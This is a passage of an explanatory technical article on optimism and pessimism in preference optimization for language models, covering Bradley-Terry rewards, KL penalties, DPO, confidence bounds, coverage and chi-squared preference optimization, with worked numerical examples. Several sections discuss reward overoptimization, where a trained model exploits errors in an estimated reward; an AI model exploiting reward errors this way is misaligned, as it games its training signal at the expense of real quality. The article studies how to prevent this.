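# Optimism and pessimism in online and offline preference optimization for language models

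## What do optimism and pessimism mean when a language model learns from preferences?

A large language model first learns to continue text, then goes through further training that shapes how it answers people. Much of this later training relies on comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. Preference optimization means training a model on these judgments. When developers use reinforcement learning to do this, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

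Preference judgments cover a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write, so any score that developers derive from them is a guess for most responses, and sometimes a bad one. A pessimistic method treats responses with uncertain scores as worse than estimated, and an optimistic method treats them as better. Both ideas come from the statistics of sequential experiments and are much older than language models.

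### From comparisons to a reward

A language model takes a *prompt*, x, and produces a *response*, y. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response, and this distribution is its *policy*. A *comparison* consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict on which is better. The verdict comes from a *labeler*, which can be a person, a preference model trained on earlier verdicts, or another language model. Before collecting comparisons, developers normally fine-tune the model on good example answers. The fine-tuned model is usually the *reference model*, π_ref, from which preference training starts.

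Labelers disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the theory treats a verdict as a random event. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a number r(x, y), its reward, and sets

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the verdicts evenly. A lead of one point wins 73 percent of comparisons, and a lead of three points wins 95 percent.

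Nobody observes r directly. Developers estimate it by maximum likelihood: out of a family of candidate functions, usually neural networks with a single number as output, they pick the estimate r̂ that makes the recorded verdicts most probable. With y₊ for the winner of a comparison and y₋ for the loser, r̂ minimizes

ℓ(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

summed over the dataset. Only differences between rewards for the same prompt enter this formula. Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing in it. Comparisons can thus establish that one answer to a medical question beats another by two points, but never that it is worth five points, or that it is better than some answer to a different question.

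### The penalized objective and its solution

A model that simply maximized r̂ would settle on one top-scoring response per prompt. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to refuse every request. The usual objective therefore charges the model for leaving the reference model:

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

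The expectation is over prompts and the responses π produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses, and β > 0 sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. It keeps the model near the responses on which the reward estimate is accurate, and it preserves variety in the model's responses.

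This objective has an exact solution, which takes one line of algebra to find. For a single prompt, moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(r, π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), with π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference model reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β). Raising a response's reward by one point multiplies its odds against another response by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A one-point error in r̂ has the same effect, so the treatment of uncertain rewards matters a lot when β is small.

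Computing π_r directly is hopeless, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. The older remedy is to train toward it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is precisely the kind of constant that cancels in a comparison. Substituting this expression into the maximum-likelihood loss, and writing π for the model in training, yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

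L_DPO(π) = − Σ log σ( β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] ).

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO still estimates a reward, using the ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference model's. This estimate is as uncertain as one from a separate reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

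### Fixed data, growing data and coverage

In *offline* learning, the set of comparisons is fixed before training begins. The basic DPO recipe, for example, samples pairs of responses from the reference model, has labelers judge them, and then trains on those judgments. In *online* learning, the current model writes new pairs, the labeler judges them, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. Online learning requires more labels, but according to *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024), even a small amount of additional preference data can greatly improve results.

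How much a model can learn from a fixed dataset depends on *coverage*, which theorists measure with a ratio of probabilities. If the dataset's responses come from the reference model, the ratio for a policy π is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Its largest value over prompts and responses measures how badly the data could underrepresent the responses π would write. For example, if π gives a certain response to a prompt half the time and the reference model gives it once in a thousand, the ratio is 500, and a thousand responses sampled from the reference model for that prompt would include it about once.

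*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two requirements for a dataset. Uniform coverage requires a modest ratio for every policy, while single-policy coverage requires it only for the policy one hopes to match, normally the best one. The difference is enormous for language. Xiong and colleagues argue that the common offline methods need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses to guarantee reaching the optimal policy, and that the exponential number of responses makes this unattainable in practice. Pessimism is appealing largely because it can work with only single-policy coverage.

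### Upper and lower confidence bounds

The ideas are easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with several arms, each with its own unknown average payout. To win the most in total, a player must divide the plays between arms that have done well and arms that are still poorly known. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, had in mind clinical trials that assign patients, one after another, to treatments of unknown value. They measured a rule for choosing arms by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best arm, and proved that the regret of any consistently good rule must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays.

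Their own rule attains that limit in the long run. It keeps track of a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those with enough plays, and considers the arms in rotation as challengers. For each challenger it computes an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest mean that the results so far leave plausible. It plays the challenger unless that bound has fallen below the leader's estimated mean. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit the 1985 paper with introducing the concept. A simpler version came from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*: always play the arm with the largest value of

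average reward + √(2 ln n / n_j),

where n counts all plays so far and n_j the plays of arm j. The second term is an exploration bonus. It shrinks as an arm accumulates plays and creeps up while the arm lies idle. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that regret stays logarithmic after any number of plays, and not only in the limit.

Pessimism subtracts the width where optimism adds it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe their penalty for offline learning as the online exploration bonus with its sign flipped. For a bandit with K options, Rashidinejad and colleagues pick the option with the highest lower confidence bound,

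average reward − √(ln(2K/δ) / (2N)),

where N is the number of observations of that option and δ is the accepted probability that some interval misses the truth.

Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses, A and B, and labelers have compared each with the same baseline response. The score is the share of comparisons won. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives these bounds:

| Response | Comparisons | Share won | Lower bound | Upper bound |
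|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1.00 (capped) |

The lower bounds favor A and the upper bounds favor B. A greedy rule, which looks only at the averages, also takes B.

Now let the true win rates be 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. B's record is then luck, and such luck is common. A response that wins half its comparisons wins at least three of four in 5 cases out of 16. If the dataset held ten such responses, there would be about a 98 percent chance that at least one scored 0.75 or better, and a greedy rule would choose it. Jin and colleagues call this *spurious correlation*. Each average is unbiased on its own, but the rule chooses using the same data that produced the errors, so it tends to pick an option whose average is too high. A large dataset doesn't rule this out. For every dataset size from 500 up, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case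 in which the best option supplies over 90 percent of the expected data and the greedy rule still loses nearly 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On fixed data, the greedy choice of B loses 0.20 expected wins per use, and training brings in no new evidence against it. The optimistic rule also picks B, but online that choice produces new verdicts. If B's share settles at 0.50 (and δ stays fixed, for simplicity), its upper bound drops below A's once B has 22 comparisons. Correcting the mistake therefore takes 18 new labels and loses about 3.6 expected wins. This assumes that the labeler's verdicts are sound on average, because more labels will confirm an error that the labeler shares.

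An optimistic rule can correct underestimates that a greedy rule may never correct, even when both learn online. Suppose B is truly better, with a win rate of 0.80, but has won only two of its first four comparisons. The greedy rule keeps choosing A, so it never collects the evidence that would change its choice. The optimistic rule tries B again because B's upper bound is still at the cap. Optimism makes overestimates common and underestimates rare, which helps because an overestimate leads to a trial that corrects it, while an underestimate can last forever.

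When no new labels will arrive, overestimating a response is the dangerous error, and pessimism limits the loss it can cause. If all the intervals hold, the chosen response is at least as good as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as any rival's lower bound. A rival's lower bound is at most two widths below its true value, so the chosen response can be worse than a rival by at most twice the width of *that rival's* interval. For A, with only two candidates, this limit is 0.19. Adding barely tested responses raises it slowly, because the width depends on the number of options K only through a logarithm. With 1,000 candidates and the same 200 comparisons for A, the limit would be about 0.31. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decisions made over many steps. Their bound also depends on how well the data cover the best policy, not on how well they cover the others.

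The two rules are not perfectly symmetric. Rashidinejad and colleagues found that no single setting of the lower-bound rule is best for every bandit dataset. When the best option makes up more than half of the data, copying the most frequent option does far better. Its error shrinks exponentially in the number of observations, while the lower-bound rule's error shrinks only as one over the square root of that number. The lower-bound rule turns into copying as the penalty grows without limit, and it becomes the greedy rule at zero penalty. But with two or more contexts, which for a language model would be different prompts, the lower-bound rule is close to optimal across the whole range of datasets.

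### From single responses to whole reward functions

A language model's reward estimate r̂ is a single function over all prompts and responses, so the natural generalization is to replace the intervals with a set of plausible reward functions, those that fit the comparisons nearly as well as r̂. A pessimistic learner scores each policy π by its lowest value J(r, π) over this set, an optimistic learner scores it by its highest, and each chooses the policy with the highest score. The optimistic learner then collects labels on its chosen policy's responses.

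If r fits the comparisons, r plus any constant fits them equally well, so the plausible values have no upper or lower limit. This doesn't affect DPO, because rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt have the same optimal policy, but it is a problem for methods that reward or penalize the level of J. Mei and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing a calibration policy, π_cal, and allowing only reward functions whose average over its responses is zero.

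A harder problem is finding the width of the set. Counting observations, as in the example with A and B, doesn't work because nearly all possible responses never appear in the data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are around 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. Any useful interval therefore has to use information from similar responses.

When the reward is a linear function of a fixed list of d features, the width can be calculated as a scale factor times √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), as Jin and colleagues do. Here φ holds the features of the case in question, and Λ is a d-by-d matrix that sums φφᵀ over the dataset and adds a small constant on the diagonal. The width is large when few data points have features in the direction of φ. Xiong and colleagues analyze RLHF under the same kind of linear assumption.

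The formula assumes fixed features, but a neural network's features change as it trains. Treating every parameter as a feature is impractical because Λ would have about 5 × 10^19 entries for a model with seven billion parameters. Using only the few thousand features of the last layer is feasible, but it leaves out errors in how the earlier layers represent an unfamiliar response, which may well be larger. Even with a good width, an optimistic method would have to search an enormous space of responses for the one with the highest bound.

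Mei and colleagues name this difficulty as a key reason why preference optimization had mostly used neither principle. Their own method adjusts the reward fit directly, so it never has to compute an interval. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, still describe how best to apply optimism and pessimism to language models as an active research topic. Whether existing methods already follow these principles is also open to argument. Mei and colleagues list DPO among the offline methods that do not implement pessimism, although DPO derives from an objective that penalizes every departure from the reference model.

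## In what sense is a KL penalty toward the reference model pessimism?

A pessimistic learner scores a policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Maximizing reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions, even though the penalty's formula contains neither a set of plausible rewards nor a count of labels. Whether this amounts to pessimism depends on how well that set matches the uncertainty about the reward that remains after seeing the comparisons.

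### The penalty as a game against an adversary

Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy π and then subtracts an amount δ(y) from the estimated reward of each response. (This δ has nothing to do with the error probability in the bandit formulas.) With a free hand, the adversary would make every reward hopeless, so a budget limits the cuts:

E_ref[exp(δ(y)/β)] ≤ 1,

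where E_ref averages over the reference model's responses. Leaving every reward alone already uses up the budget, so a cut on one response requires an increase on another. Cuts are cheap on responses that the reference model rarely writes, because those carry little weight in the average.

The most that this adversary can take from π on average is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). To see this, apply Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average):

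E_π[δ(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = E_π[log(π_ref(y) · exp(δ(y)/β) / π(y))] ≤ log E_ref[exp(δ(y)/β)] ≤ 0.

Hence E_π[δ(y)] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The cut δ*(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) reaches this limit and stays within the budget. So the penalized objective has a second form:

J(r̂, π) = E_π[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min E_π[r̂(y) − δ(y)], over all δ within the budget.

This is a version of the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which expresses a KL divergence as a maximum over functions. The worst cut, δ*, is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At the optimal policy π_r, subtracting δ* from the reward leaves every response with the same value, β log Z. δ* is also DPO's implicit reward.

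Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this game for a single decision. The adversary lowers the rewards of the options, subject to a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction. Its best strategy makes the decision maker indifferent among the options. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the idea to decisions over many steps and to any concave objective. They proved that a policy optimal for such an objective is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the reward that the adversary would choose.

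The budget comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. They proved that any policy, optimal or not, earns at least its penalized score under every reward within the budget. They computed the worst-case reward changes in a small grid world. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping toward the goal and raises the reward for stepping toward the water, which the agent should avoid. A stronger penalty protects against larger cuts but lowers the guaranteed score.

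If r* is the true reward for a language model and the error r̂ − r* fits within the budget, then J(r̂, π) is a lower bound on the true average reward of every policy π, and maximizing it is pessimism in the strict sense.

Real errors usually exceed the budget. Comparisons say nothing about the level of rewards, so set r̂ and r* to have the same average over the reference model's responses. By Jensen's inequality again, any remaining error then breaks the budget, and the guarantee weakens to

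E_π[r*(y)] ≥ J(r̂, π) − c, with c = β log E_ref[exp((r̂(y) − r*(y))/β)].

If the errors over the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then c = s²/(2β). For s = 0.2, this shortfall is 0.2 reward points at β = 0.1 and 2 points at β = 0.01. More labels can reduce s and improve the guarantee, but they don't change the penalty.

### The price of a rare response

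If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference model assigns that response probability p, then the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/p) and its penalty is β log(1/p). The penalty is the same for a policy that writes only one kind of response, such as answers in verse, if the reference model writes that kind with probability p and the policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for responses of that kind.

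| Reference probability | Price at β = 1 | Price at β = 0.1 | Price at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| One in a million | 13.82 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| One in a trillion | 27.63 | 2.76 | 0.28 |

At β = 0.1, moving entirely to behavior that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model incurs a penalty of 1.38 points. The move therefore raises the KL-penalized objective once the behavior's estimated reward is more than 1.38 points above the reference model's average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 1.38-point advantage is preferred in about 80 percent of comparisons. If the reward model overrates the behavior by 5 points, the penalty offsets 1.38 of them and leaves 3.62.

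The penalty does cap how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model when rewards have a limited range. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's coverage ratio π/π_ref never exceeds e^(1/β), as Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. At β = 0.1, a response with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can rise to about 2 percent at most. The cap loosens quickly as the reward range widens, and at a range of 1.4 it no longer limits that response.

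Part of the KL penalty reflects lost variety rather than uncertainty about the reward. If the reference model would choose each token of an ordinary 100-token answer half the time, that exact wording has a probability of 2^(−100), and a policy that always repeats it incurs a penalty of 6.9 points at β = 0.1. The penalty is the same even if labelers have judged hundreds of near-identical answers and the reward estimate is excellent.

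### When rarity means uncertainty

The KL penalty tracks real uncertainty best when the reference model wrote the responses that labelers compared, as in the basic DPO recipe. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) analyzes this case. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons then contains 200,000 responses from the reference model. A kind of response that the model writes once in a million times appears 0.2 times on average in such a dataset and has an 82 percent chance of never appearing. The reward model can only extrapolate to such responses, so it makes sense to discount them.

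The KL penalty stops matching the lower-bound rule from the bandit example when the labeled responses come from a source other than the reference model. Suppose two responses to one prompt each have a reference probability of one in a million, and experts have compared one of them with a baseline a thousand times and the other once. For two options and an error probability of 0.1, the lower-bound rule would subtract 0.04 from the first response's win rate and 1.36 from the second's, which is more than the full range of a win rate. The KL penalty is 1.38 points for a policy that always gives either response, because the amount the adversary can subtract depends only on π_ref and β.

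The opposite mismatch is also possible. If another model wrote all the compared responses, the dataset may lack answers that the reference model often gives. The penalty barely discourages those answers, even if we know little about their quality.

Even when all the responses in the data were sampled from π_ref, fitting a reward model only controls its typical error over those responses, whereas the guarantee above needs a small average of exp((r̂ − r*)/β). Suppose r̂ overrates a one-in-a-million response by 5 points. This adds only 0.000025 to the mean squared error, but at β = 0.1 it adds about 5 × 10^15 to the exponential average, which raises c to about 3.6 points. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that KL is too weak a measure of uncertainty for fixed data.

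### Pessimism over an explicit confidence set

Conversely, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows that planning for the worst reward an adversary could choose from an uncertainty set is equivalent to planning with a penalty on the policy, and that the set determines the penalty. The KL penalty and explicit pessimism are therefore the same operation applied to different sets, with explicit pessimism taking its set from the comparisons.

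Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked this out for rewards of the form θᵀφ(x, y), with d known features φ and unknown weights θ. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit weights θ̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f². The matrix Σ averages zzᵀ over the dataset, where z is the difference between the features of the two compared responses, and λ is a small constant. For a suitable λ, the radius f shrinks roughly as √(d/n) with n comparisons.
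3. Choose the policy whose worst average reward over this set is highest.

The worst case has a formula. If u is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed reference vector v, the policy's score is

θ̂ᵀu − f · √(uᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹u).

Comparisons provide no baseline for rewards, so the vector v supplies one. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the weight of the second feature but not the first. If v is zero, the first response's uncertainty grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the labels may be enough to determine which response is better. Setting v to the other response's features prevents this growth. A calibration policy provides the baseline for general reward functions.

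Zhu and colleagues also constructed a problem with four options in which choosing greedily by the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. They suggest their analysis gives a rationale for the KL penalty used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, because the penalty keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. The analogy is reasonable, but their theorem is about the confidence set, and the greedy rule that fails in their example has no KL penalty.

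The offline algorithm of Xiong and colleagues uses both devices. It maximizes

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − κ · Γ(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Γ(π) is a width like the square root above and κ sets the degree of caution. Here the KL term is part of the goal, and the Γ term handles ignorance of the reward. If v is the reference model's average feature vector, the reference model has zero width. Their bound then implies that, with high probability, the trained policy does at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective, even if the dataset covers little else. A second version subtracts a width from each response's reward separately. Its guarantee is looser, but developers can feed the adjusted reward into standard reinforcement learning.

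Zhao and colleagues likewise subtract an explicit width before applying the KL penalty. In their simplest case, where each response has a separate reward, the width for a given prompt is proportional to 1/√(np), where n is the number of labels for that prompt. As p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the width grows about 32-fold, while the KL penalty only doubles. Collecting a hundred times as many labels reduces the width by a factor of ten but doesn't change the KL penalty.

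The extra term also lets Zhao and colleagues assume less about the dataset. An earlier analysis without the term showed that the amount of data needed to come within ε of the best penalized score grows only as 1/ε, provided that the dataset covers every response. Zhao and colleagues obtained the same rate while requiring the dataset to cover only the optimal policy. Their theorems assume that the true reward lies in the class of functions the learner considers.

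A more practical route is to estimate a spread for each reward, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, let an adversary distort the distribution of each response's reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the worst-case reward is μ − s²/(2β). At β = 0.1, a response with s = 0.1 loses 0.05 points and one with s = 0.5 loses 1.25, even if the reference model is equally likely to write them. They use the same β for this adversary and the KL penalty for simplicity, but note that the two coefficients play distinct roles and need not be equal. They also derive the same penalized objective from Bayesian inference, where uncertainty *raises* the reward to μ + s²/(2β). So the KL term alone does not determine how a learner should treat an uncertain reward.

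### Three jobs for one coefficient

Discussions of the KL penalty often fail to separate its purposes, which call for different settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular regularizer in the field as of 2026. The book presents it both as a guard against exploiting the reward model, which can result in nonsensical text, and as a way to keep the model close to the strong general model it started as. The penalty also gives the objective a convenient exact solution.

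*Guarding against reward error* should matter less as labels accumulate, and its natural anchor is the distribution that produced the labeled responses. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" in this role. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

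An experiment by Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, suggests that a better reward can take over much of this job. They adjusted a reward model so that it still fitted the comparisons but gave low scores, relative to the reference model's responses, to the best-looking of many sampled responses. They then trained summarization models with and without the penalty. Another language model judged the summaries against human-written ones:

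| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly. The pessimistic reward did slightly better without the penalty than with it, even though the KL divergence from the reference model was 114, compared with 11.6 with the penalty. The best results for the two rewards were nearly equal, so the experiment shows that one form of pessimism can replace the other on this task, but with no clear gain in quality. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a win rate on summaries does not measure whether they lost other abilities.

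Developers would still want to preserve a model's fluency, variety and earlier training even if they had a perfect estimate of what labelers prefer. Comparisons of summaries, for instance, contain little information about a model's skill at arithmetic, so collecting more of them would not protect that skill. To preserve these qualities, the reference model should be the one whose behavior developers want to keep. That model is also the right reference for guarding against errors in the estimated reward only if it wrote the labeled responses.

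The closed-form solution for the optimal policy depends on the logarithm in the KL divergence. Zhao and colleagues point out that the optimal policy may have no explicit formula under other divergences. DPO relies on the closed form, so it needs some β > 0 even when the reward estimate is reliable and it doesn't matter how far the model moves from the reference.

This also resolves the apparent conflict over whether DPO is pessimistic. Its exact solution is the best policy against an adversary with a fixed budget, so it is robust in the sense of Brekelmans and colleagues. But DPO fits its implicit reward by plain maximum likelihood, and the adversary's budget does not depend on the number of comparisons, so Mei and colleagues are right, in the confidence-set sense, to list it among the methods without pessimism.

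## Is the KL penalty strong enough when the preference data are fixed?

The KL penalty is not strong enough by itself unless β is so large that the model learns little. Huang and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the penalty and real uncertainty can make DPO fail on data from which a more cautious method would learn, and they propose a small change to DPO that fixes this failure. Other theorems show that offline learning with a KL penalty can come close to the statistical optimum. Most of these results are for methods that add explicit pessimism about the reward, and all of them measure success by the penalized objective instead of the true reward.

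### Coverage of one policy and coverage of all

For comparisons between responses from the reference model, Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average ratio of probabilities, not the largest:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The reference model has C = 1. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has C = 1/p.

A method has a *single-policy* guarantee if, for any policy π*, the number of comparisons it needs to do nearly as well as π* grows with C(π*). It has only an *all-policy* guarantee if that number grows with the largest C(π) among all policies the model could represent. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are good, so that a policy giving only those has C = 2. A policy that always gives some one-in-a-million response has C = 1,000,000, and the model could represent that policy too. With an all-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons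 needed depends on the C of 1,000,000, even though the comparisons cover the good responses very well.

Overoptimization means that true quality falls while the estimated reward r̂ keeps rising. An all-policy guarantee doesn't show that a method avoids this, because greedily maximizing r̂ with no penalty has such a guarantee too. The guarantee assumes that the data cover every policy, so there are no responses with poorly estimated rewards to exploit. A single-policy guarantee holds even when most policies are badly covered. It also applies when π* = π_ref, so with enough data the trained model can't end up much worse than the model it started from.

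### How far reward accuracy carries over

Take one prompt, and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the error of the fitted reward, with both rewards shifted to have the same average over the reference model's responses. Fitting to n comparisons makes the mean squared error ε² = E_ref[e(y)²] small, roughly in proportion to 1/n. After training, however, what matters is the error on the responses that π writes. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality connects the two:

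E_π[|e(y)|] = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · |e(y)|] ≤ √C(π) · ε.

The coverage number C(π) can be written in terms of the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]. Expanding the square gives C(π) = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref), so the chi-squared divergence bounds how much reward accuracy a policy can lose by moving away from the reference model.

In the earlier example, the fitted reward overrates a one-in-a-million response by 5 points and is otherwise exact, so ε = 0.005. A policy that gives this response half the time has an average error of 2.5 points. Its C is about 250,000, so the bound is 500 × 0.005 = 2.5, which equals the average error. The policy's KL divergence is only 6.2, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty is 0.62 points. No bound of this kind can depend on the KL divergence alone, because if the response were rarer and its error larger, ε could stay the same and the average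 error could grow while the KL divergence rose only logarithmically.

A chi-squared penalty can absorb the error. For any β > 0, √C(π) · ε is at most ε + β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + ε²/(2β), and therefore

E_π[r*(y)] ≥ E_π[r̂(y)] − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − ε − ε²/(2β).

The penalized score is thus a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a shortfall that disappears as labels accumulate. For the overrated response at β = 0.1, the shortfall is about 0.005 points, compared with 3.6 points for the KL penalty. For a policy that always gives a response of probability p, the chi-squared bound grows as 1/√p, like the explicit confidence width in the method of Zhao and colleagues.

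### Replacing DPO's logarithm

In DPO, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Similar identities hold for many *f-divergences*, which average a convex function f of the ratio z = π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. The reward is then β f′(z) plus a constant for each prompt, where f′ is the derivative of f.

For the pure chi-squared penalty this identity breaks down. The slope is z − 1, which is still finite at z = 0, and the best policy gives every response with a low enough reward a probability of exactly zero. The ratio for such a response is zero whether its reward is slightly too low or far too low, so it no longer identifies the reward. Huang and colleagues solve this by keeping a KL term and using f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z. Its slope,

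φ(z) = z + log z,

falls without limit as z approaches zero, so every response keeps some probability and the identity holds. Any positive weight on the KL term would give the same statistical guarantee. The KL term is there for the algebra, and the chi-squared term supplies the pessimism. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, sort common divergences by the same condition: KL in either direction and the chi-squared mixture satisfy it, while pure chi-squared and total variation do not.

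The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm in DPO's loss with φ:

L_χPO(π) = − Σ log σ( β φ(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β φ(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) ).

The algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to the plausible range of rewards.

At β = 0.1, a one-point difference in reward between two responses requires a difference of 10 in the link function. If the weaker response stays at its reference probability, DPO makes the stronger one 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, while χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely. For rewards between 0 and R, the optimal ratio under the mixed penalty never exceeds 1 + R/β, whereas under the KL penalty it can approach e^(R/β). The tighter bound also limits how far the model can shift toward good answers. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a kind of answer that the reference model writes once in a thousand times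 can make up at most 1.1 percent of the trained model's answers, however good it is.

The main theorem concerns the average true reward V(π) = E_π[r*(x, y)], without any penalty. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and R, that the class Π of models available to training includes the optimal policy for the mixed penalty, and that the implicit rewards of two responses to one prompt never differ by more than B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model π̂ satisfies

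V(π*) − V(π̂) ≲ B e^(2R) √(C(π*) L/n) + β C(π*) + B² e^(4R) L/(βn), with L = log(|Π|/δ),

for all policies π* at once, where ≲ hides a constant factor. The term β C(π*) is the price of undervaluing a good policy, and the last term is the overoptimization that remains when β is small. The best β balances them and leaves only a loss of the same order as the square-root term. It depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance, but setting β in proportion to 1/√n still gives a loss proportional to C(π*)/√n.

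The exponential factors come from the Bradley-Terry model, in which near-unanimous verdicts contain little information about the size of a reward gap. At R = 5, e^(2R) is about 22,000, so the theorem describes how the need for data scales but can't be used to estimate how large a real dataset should be. The guarantee also requires preferences to be consistent with a single reward, but labelers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For general preferences, which allow such cycles, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a single-policy guarantee.

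### Four responses and a hundred comparisons

The difference between the two penalties shows up in a problem with one prompt and four possible responses. For n comparisons, Huang and colleagues give the two rare responses a reference probability of 1/(2n) each. With n = 100, the problem looks like this:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
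| Good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 |

The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and the one with "good" and "bad" swapped. The 100 comparisons contain 200 responses, and the chance that neither rare response is among them is 13 percent. If neither is, both functions fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. A larger dataset doesn't lower that chance, because the construction makes the two responses rarer as n grows.

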